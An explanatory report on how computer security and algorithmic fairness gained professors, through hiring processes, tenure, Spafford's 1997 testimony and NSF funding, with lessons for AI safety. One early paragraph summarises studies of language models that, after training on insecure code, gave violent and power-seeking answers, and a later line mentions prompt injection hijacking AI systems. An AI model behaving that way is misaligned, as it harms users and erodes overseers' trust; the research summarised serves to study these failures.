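# How algorithmic fairness and computer security gained university faculty, and what that suggests for AI safety

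## What does a research field need before it has professors of its own?

Computer security, algorithmic fairness and AI safety all study the harm that computing systems can suffer or cause. Much of the work in all three happens in university computer science departments and in companies, though fairness and AI safety also attract lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. Security and fairness each began with a few scattered researchers and later gained professors, conferences and doctoral students. AI safety started later, and how fast it can follow depends partly on the annual budgets, hiring committees and tenure reviews through which universities create jobs.

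Computer security is research on protecting computers, networks and data from adversaries, and it includes cryptography and privacy. A standing problem in the field is finding the flaws in a program before an attacker does. A common method, fuzzing, feeds the program millions of malformed inputs and records which ones crash it, since a crash often marks a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Someone must then repair the flaw and install the repair on every affected machine. AI has recently made finding flaws much easier than repairing them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, drawn up by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that new models raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent, and it lists faster patching among its priorities.

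Algorithmic fairness is research on measuring, explaining and preventing unjust automated decisions. Suppose a bank uses a program to predict who will default on a loan, and applies it to two groups of 100 people. In group A 50 would default, and in group B 20 would. In both groups the program catches 80 per cent of the defaulters, and 80 per cent of the people it flags would default, so by those two measures it treats the groups alike. But in group A it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is a fifth of the 50 who would have repaid. In group B it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is a twentieth of the 80 who would have repaid. A reliable borrower in group A is therefore four times as likely to be refused a loan. When default rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no adjustment can equalise all three measures, so researchers have to argue about which kind of equality matters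 in lending, bail or hiring.

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that an OpenAI model, after further training on insecure computer code, gave violent and power-seeking answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tried the same training on 12 open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained each model twice on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, then had it complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two models behaved badly in both runs, each with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The bad behaviour appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early prevented it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the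 skill the training taught.

### From a budget request to tenure

A faculty line is a permanently budgeted professorship that a university can fill and refill. Worcester Polytechnic Institute's *Faculty Search Resource Guide* (2026) describes how the private Massachusetts university creates and fills these lines. Each year the heads of department rank the positions they want, new or vacant, and justify them. The dean of each school merges these lists into one, and the provost, the university's chief academic officer, approves or refuses each request. A field can lose a line when a professor resigns or retires, because the provost then decides whether to recruit, leave the post empty or move it elsewhere.

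Supporters of a new field have to persuade a department to hire in it when perhaps nobody there works on it. Teaching needs are a large part of the case for a hire. A department head can point to overfull machine learning classes, or to a required course that nobody is left to teach, but can't make either argument for a field with no courses. *Achieving a quantum smart workforce* (2020) describes how hard it is to add faculty positions in quantum computing in a department without existing expertise. It recommends cluster hiring, in which several departments appoint people at the same time and those with expertise help those without.

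Once the provost approves a faculty position, the dean gives a search committee a strategic area, a rank and a deadline, and the committee writes an advertisement. For WPI's *Assistant Professor* (2022) posts in computer science, the department wanted people in security, systems or theory. Two years later, WPI (2024) listed programming languages, compilers, visualization, socio-technical systems, sustainable computing and high-performance computing. A student who began a doctorate with the first list in mind would have seen a quite different one before finishing. Such lists are rarely strict, and in 2022 the department promised full consideration to outstanding candidates in any area. Some posts are narrower. The University of Georgia's *Hiring Tenure Track Assistant Professor Positions* lists one opening with an emphasis on AI security and another with an emphasis on system security.

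The committee screens the applications and, with the dean's approval, brings three or four finalists to campus, usually for two days and a public lecture. A candidate from a new field may meet nobody there who can judge their work. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, looked for signs of this problem among 32,977 people who took tenure-track jobs at 355 US universities. Higher-ranked universities tended to hire people whose doctoral work was close to that of the existing faculty. In four broad fields, a rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale of interdisciplinarity was associated with 10 to 13 per cent lower odds of a job at a top-5-per-cent university. The pattern was much weaker in mathematics and computing, which is somewhat encouraging for the fields in this report. The sample includes only people who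 got jobs, so it cannot show how many candidates were rejected because the committee did not understand their work.

The head and dean then settle the offer, which covers salary, equipment, laboratory space, research staff and the new professor's course load. The money for setting up a group, known as start-up funding, is temporary. In the United States a principal investigator, the researcher who leads a group and holds its grants, normally needs outside money to keep paying doctoral students. In WPI's *Assistant Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering* post, for example, the department expects the new hire to establish "an active externally funded research program". If no agency or foundation has a funding programme for the field, its professors must describe their work as something else or run a very small group.

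The last step is tenure, a permanent appointment. Under the rules of WPI (2025), the review normally falls in the sixth year. Eight people vote, five of them from a university-wide committee and outside the candidate's department. They collect letters from external referees and evaluations from students and alumni. The candidate must show both good teaching and good scholarship, and the evidence for scholarship includes peer-reviewed papers, citations and grants. If a majority votes in favour, the case goes to the provost and then to the trustees. A candidate who is denied tenure gets one more year and must then leave. Most voters will not know the candidate's subject, so they have to rely on referees, who are scarce when a field has few senior people, and on whether the papers appeared in venues they recognise.

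### Four ways to gain professors

A field can wait for departments to hire its own PhDs, but this is slow. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), the median doctorate in computer and information sciences in 2023 took seven years from the start of graduate school. At that pace, students who enter in 2026 would look for faculty jobs around 2033, and those who found one immediately would come up for tenure near the end of the 2030s.

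Some of the first students will have to come from other disciplines, which slightly lowers their chance of admission. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 doctoral applications to one large public university. After allowing for grades and background, they found that an average change of discipline lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 per cent. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the target field seemed to offset about three quarters of this reduction, though that result was not statistically significant on their main measure. If it holds, a field with few professors is at a disadvantage because few people can write such letters. A computer science graduate who takes up fairness within computer science would not face this reduction, since the study measured distances between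 disciplines, not topics.

Field switching, in which an established professor moves some or all of their group's work into a new area, requires no new faculty position. It also seems to be the more common route. In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) traced five topics through all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that grant computer science doctorates. They counted 241 cases of a department taking up a topic. In 88 of them (37 per cent), the topic arrived with a newly hired professor; in the other 153, someone already in the department began publishing on it. For deep learning, hiring accounted for 35 per cent of adoptions, almost exactly the share expected by chance. For mechanism design, the mathematical study of rules for auctions and similar institutions, it accounted for 48 per cent, against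 21 per cent expected by chance. Morgan and colleagues suspect that deep learning was popular enough to draw in existing professors. A more specialised field may have to rely more on hiring.

Those counts make switching look easier than it is, because a department counted as having adopted a topic if one professor wrote one paper on it. Moving a whole research group is harder. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health and found that getting scientists to shift even to marginally different topics took a substantial amount of funding. Those scientists were biomedical researchers, many with laboratories and specialised staff. Computer scientists may well need less funding to switch, but they still have students halfway through a thesis and grants awarded for other work.

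Departments can also share a professor, which WPI allows in two ways. In a dual appointment, the departments split the salary and the professor takes full part in both. In a collaborative appointment, the home department pays the whole salary, and the professor joins the second department for renewable terms of up to five years and can advise its students. Both department heads must sign the request, and the provost must approve it. Joint appointments suit a field like fairness, where a computer scientist may need colleagues in law or sociology. At tenure, however, WPI may replace the usual departmental panel with one drawn from both departments, which may value quite different publications.

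An outside funder can pay for a research centre, which can hire postdocs, buy computing time and host visitors within a year or two, long before a department could add several faculty positions. A centre usually cannot grant tenure, but its leader can hold tenure in a department. Tufts University, for example, is looking for someone to lead an institute called TIAI from September 2027, and candidates should be eligible for tenure in one of the engineering school's six departments (*Employment opportunities*). A funder who wants permanent professors therefore has to persuade a department too, for instance by endowing a chair. Otherwise, the centre's researchers may have to leave when the grant ends.

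### Why professors matter for growth

Much research in all three fields goes on outside universities, so a field could produce good work with hardly any professors. It would have trouble producing researchers. Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, adapted a measure from epidemiology, the number of new infections that each infected person causes:

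R₀ = (PhD graduates per year ÷ tenured and tenure-track professors) × 20

The 20 is the length of an average career in years. For US engineering from 2006 to 2021, the result averaged 8.1, and their figures for computer science in recent years also imply about eight. So if the number of professorships stays fixed, roughly one graduate in eight can become a professor.

The same number can be used to estimate how fast a young field could grow. Ten professors who each train eight PhDs over 20 years produce four a year. If one of those four gets a faculty job in the field each year, the field's faculty initially grows by 10 per cent a year, before retirements. That growth depends on departments opening the posts, but without the ten professors there would be no graduates to fill them. Applicants are not scarce, since the National Academies found that computing programmes would admit more doctoral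 students if they had the money and faculty to train them.

It also matters where the first professors work. Morgan and colleagues found that 18 of the 205 departments in their data had trained half of all computer science faculty. When hiring brought a topic to a department, it came from a more prestigious university in 81 per cent of cases. Ten professors appointed across those 18 departments would probably train more of the next generation than ten appointed elsewhere.

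### The limits of two precedents

This report compares security and fairness because both gained faculty, at least to some degree. Other research topics had enthusiasts, workshops and perhaps some grant money, but never gained faculty positions. Without examining those topics too, it is hard to know which of the conditions that security and fairness shared led to faculty positions. The study by Morgan and colleagues has the same weakness, since they chose topics that computer scientists had already taken up widely.

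The two fields also grew in different decades. US universities awarded about 1,000 computing doctorates a year from 1997 to 2003, when security was beginning to expand, and more than 3,900 in 2023. A fairness group that formed after 2016 could recruit from many more graduates, though it could also lose people to an industry that had grown much larger.

Nobody has an agreed rule for who belongs to any of these fields. Morgan and colleagues identified each topic by searching paper titles for a list of 7 to 56 keywords, and acknowledged that this would miss relevant work. The boundaries of AI safety are especially loose. The Singapore AI Safety Institute includes defences against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI system. A professor who works on that could be counted in AI safety, in security, in both or in neither.

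Most of the available numbers come from the United States and Canada. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* is the main source on doctoral education in computing there, and it covers departments of computer science, computer engineering and information. According to the National Academies, the survey's response rate among eligible US departments has averaged 73 per cent over the past 25 years. The survey does not cover universities without doctoral programmes or fairness scholars whose only post is in a law school.

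## Why did computer security have so few professors before the late 1990s?

In early 1997 only "a few score" academics in the United States did any research or specialised teaching in computer or network security. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University gave this estimate in *One View of A Critical National Need*, a paper he wrote for a congressional hearing. By then students had been writing doctoral theses on security for more than twenty years. The field stayed small largely because the US military, its main customer, wanted a narrow kind of research. Professors who worked on anything else had trouble finding money to train students.

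### One professor and one student

Dorothy Denning's 1975 thesis at Purdue was among the very first in security, according to Purdue University's *History of Information Security at Purdue*. Her early work dealt with how to stop a program from leaking secrets through its own calculations. In her model every piece of data carries a label, and a rule sets out which labels information may flow between. Suppose a program combines a value a with a value b and stores the result in c. If L(a) is the label of a, the program is safe only when

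L(a) ⊕ L(b) ≤ L(c)

The symbol ⊕ gives the lowest label that covers both inputs, and ≤ means that information may flow from left to right. If a is payroll data and b is medical data, only people with permission to see both may read c. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a lattice.

Denning stayed at Purdue as an assistant professor. *It's been 30 years*, a history by CERIAS, the university's present security centre, dates her graduate course in cryptography to around 1980. She had no textbook, she recalled in Indiana University's *Dorothy Denning*, so she wrote *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982). Infosecurity Magazine's *Dorothy Denning* dates her security teaching to as early as 1975, but its dates are doubtful because it also traces the interest behind her thesis to public-key cryptography, which nobody published until 1976.

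Denning left Purdue in 1983 for the research institute SRI International and later worked at Digital Equipment Corporation, according to Purdue University's *Professor Dorothy Denning*. Her best-known student, Matt Bishop, finished his doctorate in May 1984 and spent almost three years at a NASA research institute before Dartmouth College made him an assistant professor in 1987. For about four years, neither of them was a professor. Purdue kept teaching the cryptography course with help from Samuel Wagstaff, a cryptographer who arrived in 1983.

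At Dartmouth, Bishop taught a survey of computer security in 1989 and a seminar on system security in 1990, and shared a cryptography course with a colleague. The students liked the courses, and Bishop (1993), in *Teaching Computer Security*, called security a "hot" topic. But he thought Dartmouth was unlikely to offer a regular three-course sequence, because it lacked the staff. Without regular security courses to staff, a department also lacked the usual argument for hiring a security professor.

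According to CERIAS, two or three universities had identifiable expertise in computer security in the 1970s and 1980s, excluding cryptography and the mathematical verification of software. Campus Technology's *Information Assurance Education* (2001) counts half a dozen US institutions that gave security and reliability a significant place in their graduate programmes around 1991.

### Research for one customer

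The military's hardest problem was the multilevel system, a single computer that holds both secret and top-secret files and serves people with different clearances. Even if the system stops people with lower clearances from opening top-secret files, a hostile program that can read those files may pass on their contents indirectly. It could fill the disk to signal a 1 and empty it to signal a 0, while a second program with a lower clearance watches how much space is free. Researchers call this a covert channel. Many of them spent their careers looking for such channels or working on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a system obeys its rules.

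This work mostly protects confidentiality (keeping information secret). Spafford joked that under Cold War doctrine the military could blow up a classified computer and shoot its users, as long as no data reached the enemy. Security also covers integrity (preventing improper changes to data) and availability (keeping systems running). A bank needs both, because its balances must be correct and its machines must work.

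Spafford argued that this bias sustained itself. Military agencies paid for research on their own problems, and researchers created journals and conferences to publish the results. Those venues did not readily accept other work. Most jobs for security graduates were with the government, its military contractors or companies that sold to the military. Few academics studied viruses, computer forensics, network security or tools that ordinary system administrators could use. Spafford added that the military had discouraged research on many of these subjects, for fear that somebody would stumble on a way into government systems.

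The neglected problems were often basic. In 1997, most of the security holes that had recently been reported came from buffer overflows, according to Bishop's *The State of INFOSEC Education in Academia*. In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the input's length, and the excess overwrites whatever lies next to that space. An attacker can choose the input so that the machine runs part of it as code. Checking the length is simple and takes very little time. Bishop also cited an early fuzzing study in which random input crashed between a quarter and a third of the utility programs on Unix systems, which were common in universities.

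The bias also affected careers. In *An Interview with Eugene H. Spafford* (Yost, 2013), Spafford says that when he was a graduate student in the early 1980s, everyone advised him against an academic career in security unless he did cryptography or formal methods, and he was not especially good at either. In the early 1990s he and an undergraduate, Gene Kim, built Tripwire, a program that warns administrators when someone has altered important files. They sent a paper on it to the field's main conference, and Spafford remembers the reviewers asking why anyone would submit something that already worked. Kim later founded a company around the tool.

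Spafford told Yost that researchers had shown testing could never find every flaw, and that funders who feared the Soviet Union paid for proofs because they wanted systems with no flaws. This fits better than the reason for the neglect given in Route Fifty's *Purdue forges top cyber research center*, that mathematicians had shown complete security to be impossible. Such a result would hardly explain why so many people were trying to prove systems secure.

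Military money did have some lasting benefits. At the time, Spafford dismissed the Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers as slow and narrow. By 2013 he thought they had led to some good systems and taught many people how to build better ones. The field might well have had even fewer academics without this funding, though a civilian funder would probably have supported a wider range of them.

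### The dispute over cryptography

Cryptographers had a more open conflict with the government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Until then, few people had worked on cryptography outside the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and intercepts foreign ones. Published research could help other countries protect their messages.

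In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that publishing work on cryptography could break arms export laws. The institute was about to hold a conference with several papers on the subject. The NSA said Meyer had written on his own initiative. Hellman presented two students' papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, because a long court case could do more damage to someone without a permanent job.

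The next year, the US Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, barring him from discussing it. Davida and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. In 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of academic computing, told Leonard Adleman, who had helped invent RSA, the best-known public-key system, that it would not fund part of a research proposal because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman objected, fearing that the NSA could classify the results, and the NSF went on funding cryptography.

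In 1981, a study group of academics and government officials proposed a compromise under which authors could send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

It is hard to say whether this dispute reduced the number of professorships, or by how much. Cryptography remained one of the two specialties that Spafford's advisers considered respectable, and by 1983 it had an international research association, with Denning as its first president. Export controls on cryptography lasted much longer than the dispute, and in 1997 Spafford still listed them among the reasons graduates thought an academic career in security was futile.

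### The Morris worm and COAST

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between Unix machines across the internet, partly by exploiting a buffer overflow. So many copies ran that the machines had little capacity left for anything else. Spafford was then a junior professor at Purdue, which had hired him for software engineering and distributed systems. His colleagues saw his security work as technical support or a hobby.

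He set up a mailing list for people fighting the worm, analyzed its code and wrote a report on how it worked. Purdue mailed out more than 1,900 copies in six months, a record for the department. A software trade association then asked him for a book on viruses, and the National Institutes of Health invited him to explain what a computer "virus" was.

The worm drew attention to work Spafford had been doing for years, and he gradually switched fields from software testing to security. Companies had shown little interest in using his testing results, but they wanted to hear about security. His first doctoral students at Purdue worked on testing, and after the last of them graduated, he took on no more in that area.

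The worm did much less to increase the number of security academics in general. In 1991 the National Research Council published *Computers at Risk*, a report on the dangers, but Spafford wrote six years later that few of its recommendations had led to action. As late as mid-1996, he could find only three dedicated security research centres in degree-granting departments at US universities.

One of them was Spafford's own COAST (Computer Operations, Audit, and Security Technology), a laboratory he and Wagstaff founded within Purdue's computer science department. CERIAS dates the founding to autumn 1991, but Spafford gave 1992 in *Wither COAST, CERIAS, and InfoSec at Purdue?* (1999) and again to Yost.

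Accounts of its first funding differ too. CERIAS credits Sun Microsystems, Schlumberger, Bell Northern Research and Hughes Laboratories. Spafford told Yost that the original funding was an award from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for work on detecting intruders. He said DARPA wanted him to promise to try to detect every intrusion. He refused because he thought this was impossible, and DARPA stopped paying after a year. He then asked companies to support the laboratory. CERIAS describes the four companies' donations as equipment, so the two accounts could both be true if DARPA paid for the first research.

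Sun, the most generous of the companies, gave workstations and a server in return for research results and access to potential employees, as Spafford recalled in CERIAS's *COAST, Machine names, Sun, and Microsoft*. IBM, Digital and two other manufacturers told him they weren't concerned with security. Microsoft also supported the laboratory. In 1996, though, a class of about two dozen students reported roughly 100 security flaws in a new version of Windows, and Microsoft replied that about 80 were expected behaviour it would not address.

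COAST's research budget eventually passed $1 million a year. But the companies funding it were paying partly for the chance to recruit, and Sun alone hired dozens of people from COAST and its successor. The money helped the laboratory grow but did little to keep its graduates in universities.

### Sixteen PhDs in five years

Spafford testified to a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science on 11 February 1997. His paper described all four centres, the newest of which had opened at Wisconsin–Milwaukee in November 1996.

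| Centre | People | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| George Mason University | Several faculty | Information systems, databases and authentication |
| University of California, Davis | 7 faculty, 4 postdoctoral staff | Verification, large systems and networks |
| Purdue University (COAST) | Almost 12 faculty, over 35 students | Host security, intrusion detection, forensics and auditing |
| University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee | 3 faculty | Applications of cryptography |

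Over the previous five years, universities in the United States and Canada had awarded about 5,500 PhDs in computer science and engineering. Of these, 16 were security PhDs from the four centres, or about three a year. Only three of the 16 graduates took academic careers, and eight were US nationals. The centres had also trained fewer than 50 master's students in research. Spafford expected the centres to produce perhaps five PhDs a year by 2000, with the same small share going into universities.

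The 16 security PhDs came from those four centres alone. Spafford acknowledged that other universities were also producing some, and Bishop, by then at Davis, named seven with security groups, including MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Even if all other universities together had produced five times as many security PhDs as the four centres, the total would have been 96, less than 2 per cent of the 5,500.

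Bishop also reported that seven of the 16 came from Davis. COAST had more faculty but could have produced at most about four of the 16, since Spafford said in a 1999 talk that the laboratory had produced four PhDs since 1992. COAST was still young, and only half of its faculty had funded projects in 1997.

Three of the 16 graduates took academic careers, which is a higher share than the roughly one in eight who can become professors when the number of posts stays fixed, though Spafford presented it as a sign of failure. The problem was that the centres had so few graduates. They had roughly 25 faculty between them, so with careers of 20 years they would eventually need more than one new professor a year just to replace those who retired, and they were supplying one every 20 months. Any growth had to come mostly from other universities or from professors like Spafford who changed fields.

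### Why graduates left, and what Spafford proposed

Spafford drew several explanations from interviews with faculty and recent graduates, beginning with pay. New PhDs from his laboratory, COAST, were getting industry offers of almost $100,000 a year. Those with a master's degree were getting about $70,000, slightly more than the average assistant professor, who earned about $67,900. Spafford calculated the professors' figure by adding 22 per cent for summer work to the nine-month average of $55,653 in the Taulbee Survey. The industry figures are for COAST graduates, who may have been unusually sought after.

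Only part of this gap was specific to security. In the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Science's *Secure Communications* (1997), Spafford said his security graduates earned $10,000 to $25,000 more than the department's other graduates. Even after subtracting the largest premium, a new PhD would have earned about $75,000 in industry, more than the average assistant professor. Universities were losing computing graduates of every kind, and security graduates were even harder to keep.

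Graduates also doubted that they would get tenure. Many believed that reviewers and tenure committees favoured theoretical work over experiments. Spafford told the subcommittee that his peers did not take practical security seriously, because nobody outside the profession seemed to value it. He offered no tenure statistics, so the evidence is mostly graduates' beliefs and anecdotes such as the rejection of Tripwire. Such beliefs can put students off even if they are wrong.

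The third difficulty was the lack of lasting support for infrastructure. Grants typically paid for a specific project over two or three years and often excluded technicians or new equipment. Spafford said that faculty sometimes spent half their time on clerical work and maintenance. Bishop described similar problems at Davis, where his group had to combine money from nine government grants to hire one administrator, and he still spent eight hours a week on administration. His group studied attacks on routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, but had to rely on simulations because it did not own a router for its experiments.

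These conditions made the centres fragile. Spafford told the subcommittee that most of them would in effect close if one senior professor left. Some senior people were receiving unsolicited offers of well over $200,000 a year.

His paper made five recommendations:

1. Offer scholarships or forgivable loans to graduate students in security, and help people already working in computing to retrain. An extra 100 trained people a year would be a huge increase.
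2. Give awards to promising doctoral students before they graduate, payable only if they take a tenure-track job and stay for a minimum number of years. The money would also help to start their research.
3. Provide the existing centres with long-term support for staff and equipment, separate from competitive research grants.
4. Build up strong programmes at other universities, without endangering the existing centres.
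5. Get companies to contribute money, staff and expertise.

He estimated that the whole package would cost $20 million to $25 million a year, roughly twenty times COAST's research budget at its height, and suggested funding it for a decade. The second proposal dealt most directly with the shortage of professors, though an award could not make a department create a post.

Spafford stood to gain from his recommendations. He directed the largest of the four centres, and his third recommendation would have paid for exactly what COAST lacked. When he spoke at the hearing, he made six recommendations, adding retraining and wider collaboration as separate points but leaving out the one about building programmes elsewhere. This does not make his figures wrong. The academic salaries and the total number of PhDs came from the Taulbee Survey, and he said openly that the 16 were not a national count.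 Bishop's paper is only a partial check on those figures, since Bishop also worked at one of the centres and took most of his totals from Spafford.

The oral history is not an independent check either, and it is less reliable than the paper on PhD numbers and NSF funding. Speaking to Yost in 2013, Spafford dated his testimony to 1998 and remembered a national total of three security PhDs a year, two of whom left the country. In 1997 he had given three a year as the output of the four centres alone, half of them US nationals, and had noted that some of the foreign graduates stayed. He told Yost that the NSF really had no programmes for security research in the 1990s, but his paper listed it among several agencies where security researchers could compete for project grants. Spafford also credited his testimony with inspiring two later federal programmes.

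## What did government money change for security after 1997?

According to CERIAS's *Ph.D.s in Cybersecurity* (2025), Spafford's testimony inspired the Centers of Academic Excellence, which the NSA started in 1999, and the Scholarship for Service, which the NSF started in 2001. The NSF also began a series of security research grants in 2001, and the next year Congress passed a law that promised much more money. Nearly all of the money was for students, courses and research projects, and departments still had to decide whether to hire a security professor.

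### Titles and scholarships

The NSA gives the title "Center of Academic Excellence" to universities that show their security teaching meets its standards, and they can then advertise the title. It soon helped universities get money too. By 2003 every university in the Scholarship for Service program held the title or an equivalent, according to written answers that the NSF's director, Rita Colwell, gave Congress, printed in the House Committee on Science's *Cyber Security Research and Development* (2003). The NSF also gave grants to universities that wanted to qualify.

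This gave department heads an argument for hiring that Bishop's colleagues at Dartmouth had lacked. A university that wanted the title, and the scholarships that could follow, needed people to teach security, but they did not have to be research professors. CAE Community's *Cybersecurity Faculty Development, Phase 2* describes the centres' later plan to relieve a shortage of teachers by training existing faculty and preparing "professors of practice", whom universities hire for their professional experience. The NSA has also paid for summer workshops like those in UCCS's *Cybersecurity Faculty Development Program*, where teachers from community colleges and universities learn to design new courses.

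The Scholarship for Service, also called CyberCorps, trains people for government jobs. Under the early terms, described in the NSF's *Federal Cyber Service*, a student received two years of support and then owed two years of work at a federal agency or national laboratory. By mid-2003 the NSF had spent about $52.9 million on 19 scholarship awards and 35 awards to build up teaching, and 200 students held scholarships. The NSF says the program's total has since reached 5,110 students, with 350 to 400 graduates a year. In 1997 Spafford thought an extra 100 trained people a year would be a huge increase.

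Few of those graduates were likely to become professors. The NSF had opened the scholarships to doctoral students by 2003, and Colwell described the graduate students as potential faculty, but a new PhD who owed the government two years of work had to delay an academic career or combine it with that work. Universities could also spend little of the money on their own staff, because the NSF's 2005 rules let them use at most 5 per cent of a scholarship grant for courses, laboratories and faculty development. On a $1 million grant, about the average for all the programme's awards up to 2003, that was $50,000, less than an assistant professor earned in a year.

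A separate part of the programme, the capacity track, paid for faculty training and new degree programmes. The NSF removed it in 2019, according to NSF's *CyberCorps(R) Scholarship for Service (SFS)*, and directed such proposals to the education strand of its research programme. The scholarships continued. For 2022 the NSF planned 12 to 16 new awards worth $20 million in total. In 2026 it made the first awards under a new name, CyberAICorps, to train students both to use AI in security work and to build AI systems that resist attack.

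### A loan for future professors

In January 2002 Senator John Edwards introduced a bill to increase the number of qualified faculty who teach advanced courses and do research in cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2002). That November a programme with the same aim became law as part of the U.S. Congress' *Cyber Security Research and Development Act* (2002).

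The programme worked like a loan. A university would use an NSF grant to pay a doctoral student's tuition and a stipend of $25,000 a year, for up to five years. After graduating, the student would owe the full amount, but the university would forgive a fifth of it for each year the graduate worked as full-time faculty at any college or university. If tuition was $15,000 a year, a student would owe $200,000 after five years, and someone who taught for three years before leaving for industry would repay $80,000. Spafford had wanted to reward only people who took tenure-track jobs, but Congress accepted any full-time faculty post.

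These traineeships were a small part of the Act. Over five years it authorised $593 million for the NSF:

| Purpose | Authorised, 2003–2007 |
|---|---|
| Research grants | $233 million |
| Research centres | $144 million |
| Undergraduate and master's programmes | $95 million |
| Traineeships for doctoral students in general | $90 million |
| Traineeships for future faculty | $25 million |
| Technical education, mainly at two-year colleges | $6 million |

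At $40,000 per student, the $5 million a year for future faculty would have supported 125 people at a time, with about 25 finishing each year. In 2003 the NSF believed the country produced about seven security PhDs a year. Even if that figure was much too low, the traineeships could have noticeably increased the supply of professors.

The Act only authorised spending. Congress had to provide the money separately, and it provided much less than the Act allowed. In 2003 the NSF's security research programmes received $28 million, compared with the $47 million the Act authorised for research grants and centres. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House science committee and had championed the Act, complained that agencies had "neither sought nor set aside adequate funding" for it.

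The committee then asked Colwell in writing whether the NSF had started traineeships to help doctoral students into academic careers. She named none. She replied that the NSF supported graduate students mainly through research assistantships, which would pay for as many as several hundred people in security that year, and that she expected this to continue. She also mentioned fellowships open to all sciences. The faculty traineeships probably never started. The NSF had planned a workshop for August 2003 on how to run them, but it is unclear what came of it. Congress amended the Act several times, but the text in force in February 2020 still authorised money for the traineeships only for 2003 to 2007.

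Two other programmes could have added academics by helping people change fields. The Act authorised fellowships at the National Institute of Standards and Technology for senior researchers who wanted to move into security, but the government requested no money for them in its 2004 budget. The Defense Department began paying security professors to take on postdocs from other fields in 2000, but ended that programme in 2003. So by the middle of 2003, all three federal schemes designed specifically to produce security academics were closing or had no money.

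### The NSF's research grants

Research grants had more success. Colwell dated the NSF's first security programme, Trusted Computing, to 6 September 2001, five days before the 9/11 attacks. Carl Landwehr arrived a few weeks later to run it. *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)* (Landwehr, Reiter and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme as the NSF's first direct venture into security, apart from some research on cryptography. That supports Spafford's recollection that the NSF had no security programme in the 1990s.

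Trusted Computing received around 140 proposals and funded about 37 of them, with just under $5 million. It then grew into a broader programme, Cyber Trust, with a budget of $25 million or more. In 2004 Cyber Trust received 390 proposals and made 32 awards worth $31 million, according to *Cyber Security* (2005), by the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee. Funding had grown more than sixfold, but the number of awards had fallen slightly because the average award had risen from about $135,000 to almost $1 million. The success rate for proposals fell from 26 per cent to 8 per cent, which was a third of the usual rate at the NSF.

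Reviewers judged at least a quarter of the 2004 proposals worth funding, so more than 60 good projects got nothing. This was a serious problem for assistant professors who needed grants to win tenure. Some could apply elsewhere in the NSF. The NSF's overview of its 2004 awards includes ten security projects funded through CAREER, a program for faculty who do not yet have tenure. (The overview lists 35 Cyber Trust awards instead of 32.) One CAREER award went to Adrian Perrig of Carnegie Mellon University, to protect networks of small sensors from eavesdropping and false messages.

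The overview also suggests how grants could enlarge the field without new positions. The recipients that the NSF lists include people who worked mainly on operating systems and networks. David Wetherall and Thomas Anderson of the University of Washington proposed to change the internet so that a computer would need another's permission before sending it much traffic, which would make it harder to knock a website offline by flooding it. Specialists in signal processing and computer graphics at Columbia University planned to detect doctored photographs by looking for inconsistent shadows and geometry. Robert Morris, who had released the 1988 worm and was now at MIT, shared a grant for an operating system that would let one program monitor and block another's actions.

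Cyber Trust was strictly a research program. Every proposal had to include some education or training, but the NSF told people who only wanted to write a curriculum or set up a teaching laboratory to apply elsewhere. This suited faculty seeking tenure, because papers and research grants count for more in tenure decisions than a new teaching laboratory does.

After two more name changes, the programme became Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), which draws on about half a dozen of the NSF's research directorates. In 2022 Landwehr and colleagues found more than 1,000 active awards, together worth nearly $400 million over their lifetimes. If the average award ran for four years, the NSF was spending roughly $100 million a year. The research had spread well beyond the military problems of the 1980s. For example, Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington and Kevin Fu began studying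 wireless medical implants in 2006, and found that an unauthorised person could change the settings of a heart defibrillator.

### The reports of 2003 and 2005

Meanwhile, researchers were trying to agree on what the field should do. In November 2003 the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, and the NSF brought 50 computer scientists to the Virginia countryside. Spafford and Richard DeMillo, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, led the meeting. It produced four "grand challenges", and in 2023 the original participants met again to grade the progress, as Georgia Tech's *Pass or Fail?* recounts:

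1. End widespread viruses, spam and denial-of-service attacks within ten years (B-).
2. Learn to build large, trustworthy systems for infrastructure and elections (F).
3. Give ordinary users security and privacy controls they can understand (D).
4. Measure the risks to information systems as well as banks measure financial risk (incomplete).

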